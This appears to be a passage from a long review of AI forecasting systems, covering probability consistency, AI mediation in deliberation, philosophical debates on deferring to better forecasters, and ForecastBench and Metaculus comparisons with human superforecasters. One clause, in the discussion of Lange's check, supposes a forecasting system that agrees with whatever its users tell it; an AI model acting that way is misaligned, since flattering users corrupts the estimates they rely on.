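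The way a model is asked for probabilities also affects how consistent they are. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on how far its probabilities for a statement and its negation were from adding up to 1. The gap was 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities from the model's first token and 0.122 when the model stated them in words. This supports Keeling and Street's doubts, since it is unclear which method, if either, measures the model's degree of belief. Inconsistency alone doesn't show that a model has no beliefs, because people also give inconsistent probabilities. But the larger the gap, the harder it is to say what an AI forecaster's view is.

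### Four roles in a deliberating body

Whether AI can take part also depends on the role. A member of a deliberating body can supply evidence, propose options, mediate between other members, or vote. A member who supplies evidence needs to be reliable, but the others can check the evidence or ignore it. A good proposal can come from any source, because the group still has to choose it. A mediator needs to represent each side fairly, because mediators influence what the group thinks it agrees on. Voting is different because a vote counts even when the voter's reasons are bad.

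Work on forecasting mostly supports the first role. Yuan and colleagues' result suggests that an AI forecaster's reasons, as well as its numbers, can be useful evidence, though another model, rather than a group of people, used those reasons.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known experiment on AI mediation. They tested a system called the "Habermas Machine" with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, and the system drafted statements that the whole group might accept. Participants ranked the drafts and criticised the winner, and the system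 then wrote revisions for them to rank.

The system chooses its drafts by simulating an election. One language model writes many candidate statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system then picks a winner using a ranked-choice voting rule, which prevents nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues made one person the mediator in each of 75 groups of six, with a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44% of the time. The system's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the human mediators', but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training, so the result does not show that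 the system would beat a professional mediator.

Groups were also less divided after using the system, but not after simply exchanging opinions. In a separate test with 50 groups, participants preferred revisions that took their criticisms into account over revisions written without them, so the system was making use of what they had said. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

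Both the main experiment and the assembly support using AI as a mediator, and partly as a proposer of options, because the system wrote the statements that people ranked. Neither shows that AI should supply evidence or vote. The system worked from the participants' opinions, and people can agree on a statement that is false. The system predicted how participants would vote, but they cast their own votes on its drafts.

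Mediation still gives the designers influence. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that they could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. An earlier version of the system compared rules that ranged from counting everyone equally to considering only the person who disagreed most. The paper also reports that the 2024 system gave minority views too much weight after reading the criticisms. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the experiment, concludes that AI should support the human side of deliberation.

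AI mediators still require people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore explores giving this work to AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This comes closer to letting AI vote. One reason for caution is that people's views shifted during deliberation in the Habermas Machine experiment, so a representative that knows only what someone thought beforehand would have to guess how the discussion would have changed their mind.

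### A voice without a vote

An intermediate view is that AI systems may contribute to a discussion and answer questions but should not have a vote. Others share Majszak and Sartori's doubt that AI fits neatly into the existing categories. Coeckelbergh describes Freiman's idea of "technology-based belief", which people get from conversational AI. It differs from belief based on testimony because no person vouches for it, and from belief based on an instrument reading because the information comes in ordinary language.

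A group has good reasons to withhold the vote from an AI system. It can give a poor argument little weight, but it has to count every valid vote. An operator could run a hundred copies of a system, and it is unclear whether they should have one vote or a hundred. Votes in a citizens' assembly also give people a say over rules they will have to live under, and nobody has shown that an AI forecaster has a comparable interest in the result. Firms already have a similar position in politics. They can submit evidence to a parliamentary inquiry and legislators can question them, but they cannot vote in national elections.

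These reasons are weaker for a panel that only estimates facts. If five economists average their forecasts of inflation, adding an AI forecast to the average gives the AI something like a vote, but it doesn't take away anyone's right to a say. The panel can also adjust the weight it gives the AI's forecasts as the AI's record becomes clearer.

Denying an AI system a vote also does little to limit its influence. If all twelve members of a panel adopt its estimate, the system has in effect settled the question without voting.

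## Whether to defer to a better forecaster, weigh its estimate or discount it

Whether those twelve panel members would be right to adopt the estimate depends on how people should respond to a better forecaster. Suppose one member thinks a government has a 30% chance of falling by June, and an AI forecaster with a better record than hers gives 10%. If she defers, she adopts the 10% and sets her own reasons aside. If she weighs the estimate, she combines it with those reasons and might settle on 15%. If she discounts it, she decides that the system's good record is a poor guide to this question and might stay close to 30%.

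### Replacing one's own judgement

Philosophers call this kind of deference preemption. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) argues that an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. On her account, a person is justified in treating someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. Zagzebski wanted to defend traditional authorities such as the Catholic Church, but according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, she allows that an authority can be an object or even a strategy. An AI forecaster could therefore qualify even if it is only an instrument.

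The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined an investor deciding whether to sell some shares. She knows only that a financial expert makes the right decision more often than she does. Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* explains why Raz thought she should simply follow the expert. Whenever she follows her own view instead of the expert's, she makes mistakes at her own higher rate, so only complete deference can bring her record up to the expert's.

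Suppose the expert is right in 80 of 100 decisions and the investor in 60, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right about 48 times and both wrong about 8 times. In the other 44 cases they disagree, and the expert is right in 32 of them. The investor makes 80 correct decisions if she always follows the expert, but only 70 if she keeps to her own view in half of the disagreements.

Someone who defers to an expert might hope to do better by keeping her own view only when she feels sure the expert is wrong. A defender of preemption can reply that this works only if her feeling of certainty picks out the expert's mistakes. If it does, she is the better judge of those cases, and the expert was never an authority for her on them.

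Keren accepts that people should sometimes believe preemptively, but he thinks Raz's argument fails to show it. The investor can only sell or not sell, whereas someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. The expert in the example is wrong in 14% of the cases where the two agree and 27% of those where they disagree. If the investor believed the expert only when they agreed, she would hold 8 false beliefs instead of 20, but also 48 true beliefs instead of 80. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much she minds being wrong.

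The investor can adjust more finely by using probabilities. If she gives the expert's answer an 80% chance every time, her Brier score is 0.160. If she gives it 86% when she agrees and 73% when she disagrees, her score improves to 0.156. Her own opinion therefore contains some information, even though she is the worse judge. The gain is small, and it disappears if the expert already knows everything she knows, because she would then be counting the same evidence twice.

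Keren also objects that a source can be more reliable than oneself and still be unreliable. In his example, someone who is very likely to be wrong about a question knows that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to be wrong. That doesn't justify believing what Sue says. Keren concludes that, to be justified in deferring, a person also needs grounds for thinking that the authority has good reasons for its belief. An AI forecaster might predict the wars of the 2050s better than anyone on the panel and still do little better than chance.

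### Formulas and broken legs

Psychologists have studied what happens when people can defer to a rule that is more accurate than their own judgment. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a parolee would reoffend. A clinician could study the case and judge it as a whole, or someone could enter a few facts about it into a formula based on past cases. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

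Meehl also described a case in which a person should override the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, because he nearly always does. An observer learns that he has just broken his leg and is in a cast from the hip down. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, but the observer is clearly right to expect him to stay at home.

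People could improve on the formula by occasionally overriding it if they could reliably recognise such cases, but Meehl doubted that they could. In 1989 he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who were free to override a formula saw too many exceptions, and their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. The broken leg is unusual because the fact is certain, the formula clearly doesn't include it, and its consequence is obvious without a theory. A clinician's impression that a patient is unusually determined to recover has none of these features.

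An AI forecaster differs from Meehl's formulas because it can search for facts its designers never thought of. If a newspaper had reported the professor's accident, the system might well find the report and lower its estimate. People therefore have fewer genuine exceptions to find, and most of these depend on private or very recent information. The exceptions are also harder to recognise, because anyone can read the list of variables in a formula, but few users will read everything a system consulted to find out what it missed.

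Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs. This summary comes from EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, an encyclopedia entry that cites his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument resembles Raz's, but with a larger gap in ability between the adviser and the person advised. If the expert were right 99 times in 100, the investor would be right in only about one in 67 of their disagreements, so she would have almost nothing to gain by following her own opinion.

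Today's AI forecasters are no better than the best human forecasters, so they don't meet Bostrom's condition, though they may already be much better than an ordinary committee member. His principle is also about what a superintelligence believes, but people would have only what it told them, which could be false even if it knew far more than anyone.

### Weighing the estimate with other reasons

Lange grants that preemption looks especially attractive for AI because some systems have an excellent record in a narrow field and do not get tired. But he thinks three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine.

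An authority may have overlooked something a layperson knows. Lange worries that users will be slower to suspect this of an AI system, because its impressive record and hidden workings encourage them to assume it has considered everything. FutureSearch's system could not have read a private email in which the project's chief scientist said she was about to resign, but someone who sees that it consulted 212 sources on respiratory infections might reasonably think it had missed nothing.

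People can also get stuck with a bad authority because it shapes how they judge everything, including the authority itself. Lange thinks AI makes this worse by influencing what people read, often without their noticing. He adds that AI systems lack the signs of failure that people look for in human experts, such as hesitation or incoherence. This is less true of AI forecasters, since a forecast of 55% expresses doubt, and Paleka and colleagues' tests found a good deal of incoherence, though a user who asks only one question will not see it.

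His remaining objection is that preemption requires people to give up their own reasons, and an AI system may offer nothing to replace them. A doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan mattered no longer has any medical grounds for her view. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), argues that preemption has particularly odd results when the person already agrees with the authority. A virologist who has worked out why a cold vaccine will fail would have to stop relying on that work once she learned that an AI forecaster agreed.

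Defenders of preemption can answer that the virologist only has to stop counting her reasons towards the probability. She can still use them to understand the subject and explain it to others. The objection is also weaker when a system gives its reasons, as FutureSearch's did, provided those reasons really explain its estimate.

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which a person adds the AI system's estimate to her other reasons. He names four situations in which she should withhold deference or reconsider it:

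- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees with it.
- She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

In all other cases, she defers, which makes his view closer to preemption than its name suggests. By his definition, the user always combines the estimate with her own reasons, but his rule has her adopt the estimate unless one of the four conditions applies. Some defenders of preemption also let people stop deferring when they have evidence that the source is unreliable. Jennifer Lackey's *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* rejects any general policy, concluding that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

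To follow Lange's rule, a user has to know which kinds of question the system has been tested on, keep checking its record, look for other authorities, and know the subject well enough to notice what the system left out. Lange sees benefits in this effort. Experts who have to stay alert are less likely to lose their skills, and the need for someone to catch errors is a reason to keep people in control, apart from accountability. The rule also explains why it can be reasonable to distrust a system with a poor record. He accepts that few current systems would qualify as authorities, though he thinks some medical imaging systems come close.

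Meehl's research suggests that the fourth condition is the one people will abuse. Almost anyone who dislikes a forecast can think of something the system may not have considered. Lange mentions a useful check, which is to give the system the missing reason and ask it to update its estimate. If the panel member has heard that two ministers plan to resign, she can add this to her question. If the estimate then rises from 10% to 25%, the system had probably not already accounted for the plan. If it stays at 10%, she has to explain why the resignations matter more than the estimate implies. The check is less informative if the system tends to agree with whatever its users tell it, and she can't use it if she has promised to keep the plan secret.

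### Discounting forecasts of unprecedented events

Some critics think certain forecasts deserve almost no weight, however good the forecaster's record. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of this view in their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They discuss human estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but most of their argument applies equally to estimates from machines.

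Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, unlike someone who publishes odds on a horse race, so it needs a forecast that it can explain and justify. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find forecasts useful. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

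The forecaster might reason inductively from similar past events, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Greece leaving the eurozone is harder to forecast, but Philip Tetlock points out that one can still compare it with failed negotiations or with countries withdrawing from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but these provide little evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

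They admit that this is a difference of degree, because no event has a perfect set of precedents. But if the quality of the precedents varies by degree, the discount should too. Weak precedents are a reason to give a wide range and to expect large revisions. It is harder to see why an estimate should become worthless past a certain point.

A forecaster can also reason deductively, from a theory of how the event would come about. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can then use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to destroy agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no comparable theory exists for AI. Some forecasters have assumed that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain, but that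 assumption is shaky, and it would not help them estimate the chance of losing control of the system.

A forecaster without a theory can still break an event into steps and estimate each one. This makes the reasoning easier to examine, but the uncertainty grows quickly. If an event requires four steps, and the chance of each, given the earlier ones, is somewhere between 50% and 80%, the chance of the event is between 6% and 41%.

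That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

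People often trust a forecaster because of her record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on elections would not make anyone believe her if she announced that aliens were about to land. They also argue that a record is very weak evidence of how well someone estimates small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. By their calculation, the two would have to answer about a trillion questions for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

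That figure is so large partly because the two forecasters in the calculation answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 questions would be enough, or roughly 800 if every event had a true chance below 1%. So exaggerated small probabilities can be detected in principle, but someone would have to collect hundreds of settled questions about rare events, and those events might still be nothing like human extinction.

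Another reply is that governments can't avoid relying on some estimate of the risk, even if they express it in words rather than numbers, as the joint chiefs did for Kennedy. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it.

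Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. This is a reasonable political principle about who has to justify a policy, but it doesn't address how likely an event is. It also offers little guidance to a charity deciding how to spend its own money. They think people can usefully forecast some things about AI, such as when it will reach particular milestones or how it will affect jobs, because such events recur often enough for forecasters to build a relevant record.

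### The treaty forecast

Scott Alexander had to choose between these approaches when he received a forecast he disliked. In his Astral Codex Ten post, he describes asking two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The movement he belongs to had recently put its money and energy into achieving such a treaty. He admits to an "uh oh" moment, but he set the figures aside because he thought the question was outside the range these systems are probably good at. He calls this "a bad look", since the same post predicts that others will stubbornly ignore AI forecasters.

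His reason is respectable. It is the first of Lange's four conditions, and these systems have earned their records mostly on questions that close within months. Alexander adds that AI experts, including safety advocates, have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. But a treaty depends on diplomacy at least as much as on technology, and superforecasters made their name by forecasting international politics. There are therefore more grounds to distrust the forecast if the treaty is classed as a question about AI than if it is classed as one about relations between great powers, and a person who wants the treaty will find the first classification more attractive.

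One test of whether such a discount is principled is whether the person applies it evenly. Alexander did not dismiss the forecasts about respiratory infections in 2040 as outside the systems' range, though they also address a long-range question about a whole society. If both systems had given the treaty a 60% chance, campaigners in his movement might have quoted that figure to donors. If they would have, they can't consistently dismiss the 1%.

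Shock at an estimate is not in itself a reason to discount it. In *Preemptive Authority*, Thomas Grundmann considers expert judgements that strike laypeople as outrageous. Because some of them are true, he concludes that outrageousness alone does not justify rejecting a judgement, though people may have other grounds. Alexander offered other grounds, but he began looking for them only after seeing the number. His case would have been stronger if he had written down in advance which kinds of question he would trust the systems on.

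The figure Alexander puts in place of the 1% also matters. Philosophers distinguish evidence that a claim is false from evidence that its source is unreliable. He has the second kind, which weakens the support for 1% but doesn't support 10% or 30%. A higher figure needs separate evidence, such as the history of arms control agreements between rival powers or signs that both governments want a deal. Without it, he should be less certain about the treaty, and the true chance could be below 1% as easily as above it.

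He could also accept the forecasts and still support the campaign. A looser agreement without cryptographic checks could be much more likely than this particular treaty. The forecasts also don't show how much the campaign would achieve. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point about asteroids. If people would certainly divert any large asteroid, the chance of a disastrous impact is close to zero, but people still need to divert asteroids. If the chance of a treaty is 0.2% without the campaign and 1% with it, the campaign makes a treaty five times as likely, but if the chance is 1% either way, the campaign has no effect on it.

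FutureSearch added a feature for causal questions of this kind after reading a draft of Alexander's post, so he could ask its system directly, although nobody can fully check the answer afterwards. Even a small increase might justify the expense if enough is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn about this kind of reasoning, in which almost any probability seems to justify almost any expense if the stakes are large enough. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists justifies belief because the reward would be infinite.

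### Facts that would decide between the rules

The best rule for a person depends partly on how much more accurate the system is than she is on the same questions. A superforecaster whose record matches the system's has no reason to defer to it. A legislator whose forecasts have never been scored may have good reason to defer, but she can't be sure because she doesn't know how accurate she is.

Whether someone should defer to the system also depends on what she knows that it doesn't. A diplomat who has attended the treaty talks may have something to add even if she is a worse forecaster in general, but a columnist who has read the same newspapers as the system probably has much less to add, however strongly he disagrees with it.

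People can test whether they are good at recognising broken legs, the unusual facts that justify overriding a system's estimate. Before the outcome is known, they can record the system's estimate, their own revised estimate and their reason for revising it. If the revisions improve their Brier score over a long series of questions, they should keep revising. If the revisions make it worse, as they did for many of the clinicians, they would do better to defer, even when their reasons seem convincing.

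The size of any discount should depend on how quickly accuracy declines as questions reach further into the future and become less like those already scored. If accuracy declines slowly, a forecast for 2040 still deserves substantial weight. If accuracy has almost disappeared after five years, Alexander was right to set the treaty figures aside, but he should also set aside the forecasts about colds.

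Raz's argument also assumes that the expert gives the investor the same advice that earned his good record. If the expert was right 80 times in 100 when trading for himself but tells clients to buy whatever he wants to sell, the investor would be better off relying on her own judgement.

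## Whether AI matches the best human forecasters

Two organisations run most of the public tests comparing AI with human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, and the forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between people and AI forecasters, which it calls bots. In both organisations' tests, the best AI systems are now about level with the best people, and neither organisation has shown that AI is clearly ahead.

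### The parity claim on ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions, half dataset questions and half market questions. A program writes the dataset questions from templates, using regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus and are more often about one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because language models are well suited to looking up data and working out historical rates.

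The human forecasts in this comparison are few and old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the public data, reports that 39 superforecasters made forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. Current AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute corrects for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due from the forecaster's Brier score. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on questions where the price scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. Cassi's system has a slightly better adjusted score of −0.022.

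In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. AI systems had matched them on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system had now become the first to rank above them on market questions. The institute also tested whether the overall gap between the superforecasters and each leading system could be due to luck. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16.

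A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference between two forecasters, not that they are equally good, and a small human sample makes such a result more likely. The institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time and that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. It also says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have been published by early December.

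### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment replied to the institute a week later with *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI. It objected that the institute had compared constantly improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work.

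An old score can still serve as a standard, as an old running record does. The difficulty correction is a bigger problem, because it assumes that market prices were as hard to beat in 2024 as they are now. If traders with AI systems have made prices more accurate since then, today's systems face a harder test than the superforecasters did. The objection that the superforecasters worked alone is stronger, because teams beat individuals in the Good Judgment Project. Superforecasters working in teams would probably have set a higher standard for AI on ForecastBench.

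The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment also argues that these are really dataset questions, since a sports or climate database can settle them. But how a question is resolved has little bearing on how hard it is to forecast; elections aren't easy to predict just because anyone can look up who won.

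Its most serious objection is that a model may be copying market prices and adding almost nothing of its own. ForecastBench lets forecasters use the market price provided with each question. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Good Judgment finds the same weakness in a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did only as well as the market. The system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast. Before the Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was for a time below 90%. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters scored better, but only slightly. When the event happens, a forecast of 100% scores 0, the best possible score, and a forecast of 92% scores 0.006.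 If the Fed had left rates alone, the superforecasters would have received the worst possible score.

### What a copied price would score

Dominus's reanalysis works out how well a forecaster would do on ForecastBench by simply copying the price. The institute publishes market scores on a scale where higher is better and a forecaster who always says 50% gets about 50:

market score = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)).

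C is the average squared error of the market price over all market questions, and it was 0.0769 in August 2026. The superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 therefore converts to 75.6, and Cassi's system gets 76.6.

The market price that forecasters see is ten days older than the one the institute uses to correct for difficulty, and the older price's Brier score is worse by 0.0076. A forecaster who always copied the older price would therefore have an adjusted score of 0.0076 and a market score of 70.93, less than five points below the superforecasters and less than six below Cassi's system. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher.

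Dominus also tested each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly more accurate. But about 90 entries had results consistent with being exactly as good as the price, and if they all were, about two would pass the uncorrected test by luck.

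Dominus thinks it is fair to read these two results without the correction, because others had singled out both entries before the reanalysis. That reason is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it came top on much the same data.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the adjusted scores compare them with the newer, more accurate price from the due date. An entry that exactly copied the price it was shown could therefore count among the 442. The newer price is still a reasonable standard for systems with web access, because they could have looked it up.

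The superforecasters saw the market prices too, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so forecasters had little to add on those questions.

These scores are weaker evidence of how AI would do on a question with no market, such as whether colds will halve by 2040. The institute has run its own basic models on the same market questions with and without the market price. With the price, the models scored 68.1, which is worse than if they had just copied it. Without the price, they scored 51.5, barely better than always saying 50%. The best systems have better search tools and scaffolds than these models, but nobody has published the same comparison for them, so it is hard to tell how much, if anything, the market price contributes to their scores.

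Dominus also found that the superforecasters' market score on the leaderboard fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The average question had become harder, which raised C and lowered everyone's score. Comparing an AI system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would therefore make the system look worse than it is.

### Professionals against bots

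Metaculus avoids several of these problems by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. Metaculus reports that in its spring 2026 contest, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that were later scored. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site and their clear explanations, answered a random 99 of those questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

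Metaculus then compared a team of all ten professionals with a team of the ten bots that had done best on the other 198 questions. Choosing the bots on separate questions meant that a bot couldn't get onto the team by being lucky on the questions used for the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

If the event happens, the bot team's score is

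100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability).

If the bots assigned the actual outcome a 60% probability and the professionals assigned it 70%, for example, the bots score −15.4. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the professionals did better. An average of −20 means the bots assigned the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals, and an average of −1.25 means roughly 1% less.

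| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies the interval in the last row. The summer result is therefore consistent with either the professionals or the bots being several points better. The change from spring to summer was also too small to be evidence of progress.

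The change between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much harder to attribute to luck, because the two confidence intervals are far apart. The bots had shown no clear improvement over the four earlier contests, and then most of the gap disappeared within a year. In July 2026 Good Judgment was still quoting Metaculus's statement that its professionals had led the bots "by a large margin", which is accurate for most of the earlier contests but not for the latest two.

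The two teams' averages were close, but their strengths may have differed. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bot team was behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) and ahead on numeric questions (3.47). The samples were small, and Metaculus advises against putting much weight on these figures, but they fit the ForecastBench results, where AI caught up first on questions about data series.

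Individual bots have trailed the professionals by more than the bot team has. In spring, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and in summer four of them did. This may be because combining forecasts helps bots more than it helps professionals. The professionals had already seen one another's forecasts and arguments, so each person's forecast probably included some of what the others knew.

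A contest of this size can detect a large gap but not a small one. If scores varied from question to question as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need roughly 800 questions to confirm a real lead of 1.25 points. Asking the professionals that many would take about eight seasons, and the bots would have changed long before then.

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The projection covered general-purpose models that all use the same simple prompt. Purpose-built systems are further ahead. Astral Codex Ten reports an earlier Metaculus estimate that a good scaffold improves performance about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. By that estimate, purpose-built systems would overtake the professionals around autumn 2026, which is roughly consistent with the close results in spring and summer.

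### Larger teams of bots

In Metaculus's tests, small teams of the best bots forecast better than large teams. Metaculus added bots to the team in order of their performance on the separate questions. In spring the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, though the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. In summer Wilson again found that teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. All 274 bots together scored −12.08, worse than the top ten in the first of these contests two years earlier.

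The likely reason is that each added bot helps to cancel out the other bots' errors but also moves the median towards its own forecast. After the first few good bots, further bots cancel little more error, especially if they run on similar models, but weaker ones still pull the median in the wrong direction. Similar models were common in spring. When Metaculus surveyed the bots' makers, the ten whose bots had done best all reported using recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. Agreement among a hundred bots may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent forecasters.

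### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete individually against anyone who wants to enter. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026. AI systems also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

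In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that Cup, so the result surprised people who follow these contests closely. But each Cup has only about fifty questions. Suppose one forecaster has a 55% chance of beating another on any given question. Over fifty independent questions, she would still win fewer than her rival about one time in five. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be both skilled and lucky.

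The rankings are unstable. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, according to Astral Codex Ten. One of Preseen's bots had fallen to fortieth. Three AI systems in the top five are better evidence than a single winner, but less so if the systems share underlying models and tend to be right on the same questions.

Entrants in the Cup also score better the longer they stay close to the right answer, so updating often helps. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, says its system read Amharic election results from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for another. A person could do either, but few would do it for every question throughout a four-month contest.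 De Neufville thinks AI is now close to the best human forecasters, but he compares these tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove the two are equal.

In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cited ForecastBench and the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. The contests with professionals support the claim that AI forecasters equal top humans, but the evidence that they beat them comes mainly from the Cup, whose human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world.

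### Trading profits

Companies that make AI forecasters also point to the money their systems have earned. One of Preseen's developers says his system turned $35 into about $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. FutureSearch says its portfolio has beaten the stock market by 25%. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's bets on Kalshi gained 6% between June and September on an initial $100,000.

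These claims come from companies with something to sell, and they are hard to interpret even if every figure is accurate. To turn $35 into $2 million in seven months, a trader has to multiply his money almost fivefold every month. Many people may have tried something similar with a small stake, and those who lost it had no reason to tell a journalist. The developer told Scott Alexander that he couldn't repeat the result, because his system had already taken the easy money and similar systems were now competing with it.

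An AI system can also profit without making better forecasts, by checking hundreds of small markets a week and betting on the few where the price looks wrong. A person might need hours to find one such market. This may explain how some systems could make money on prediction markets even though Dominus found none that clearly beat the price on ForecastBench, where a system has to answer every question and can't skip those where the price seems about right, as a trader can.

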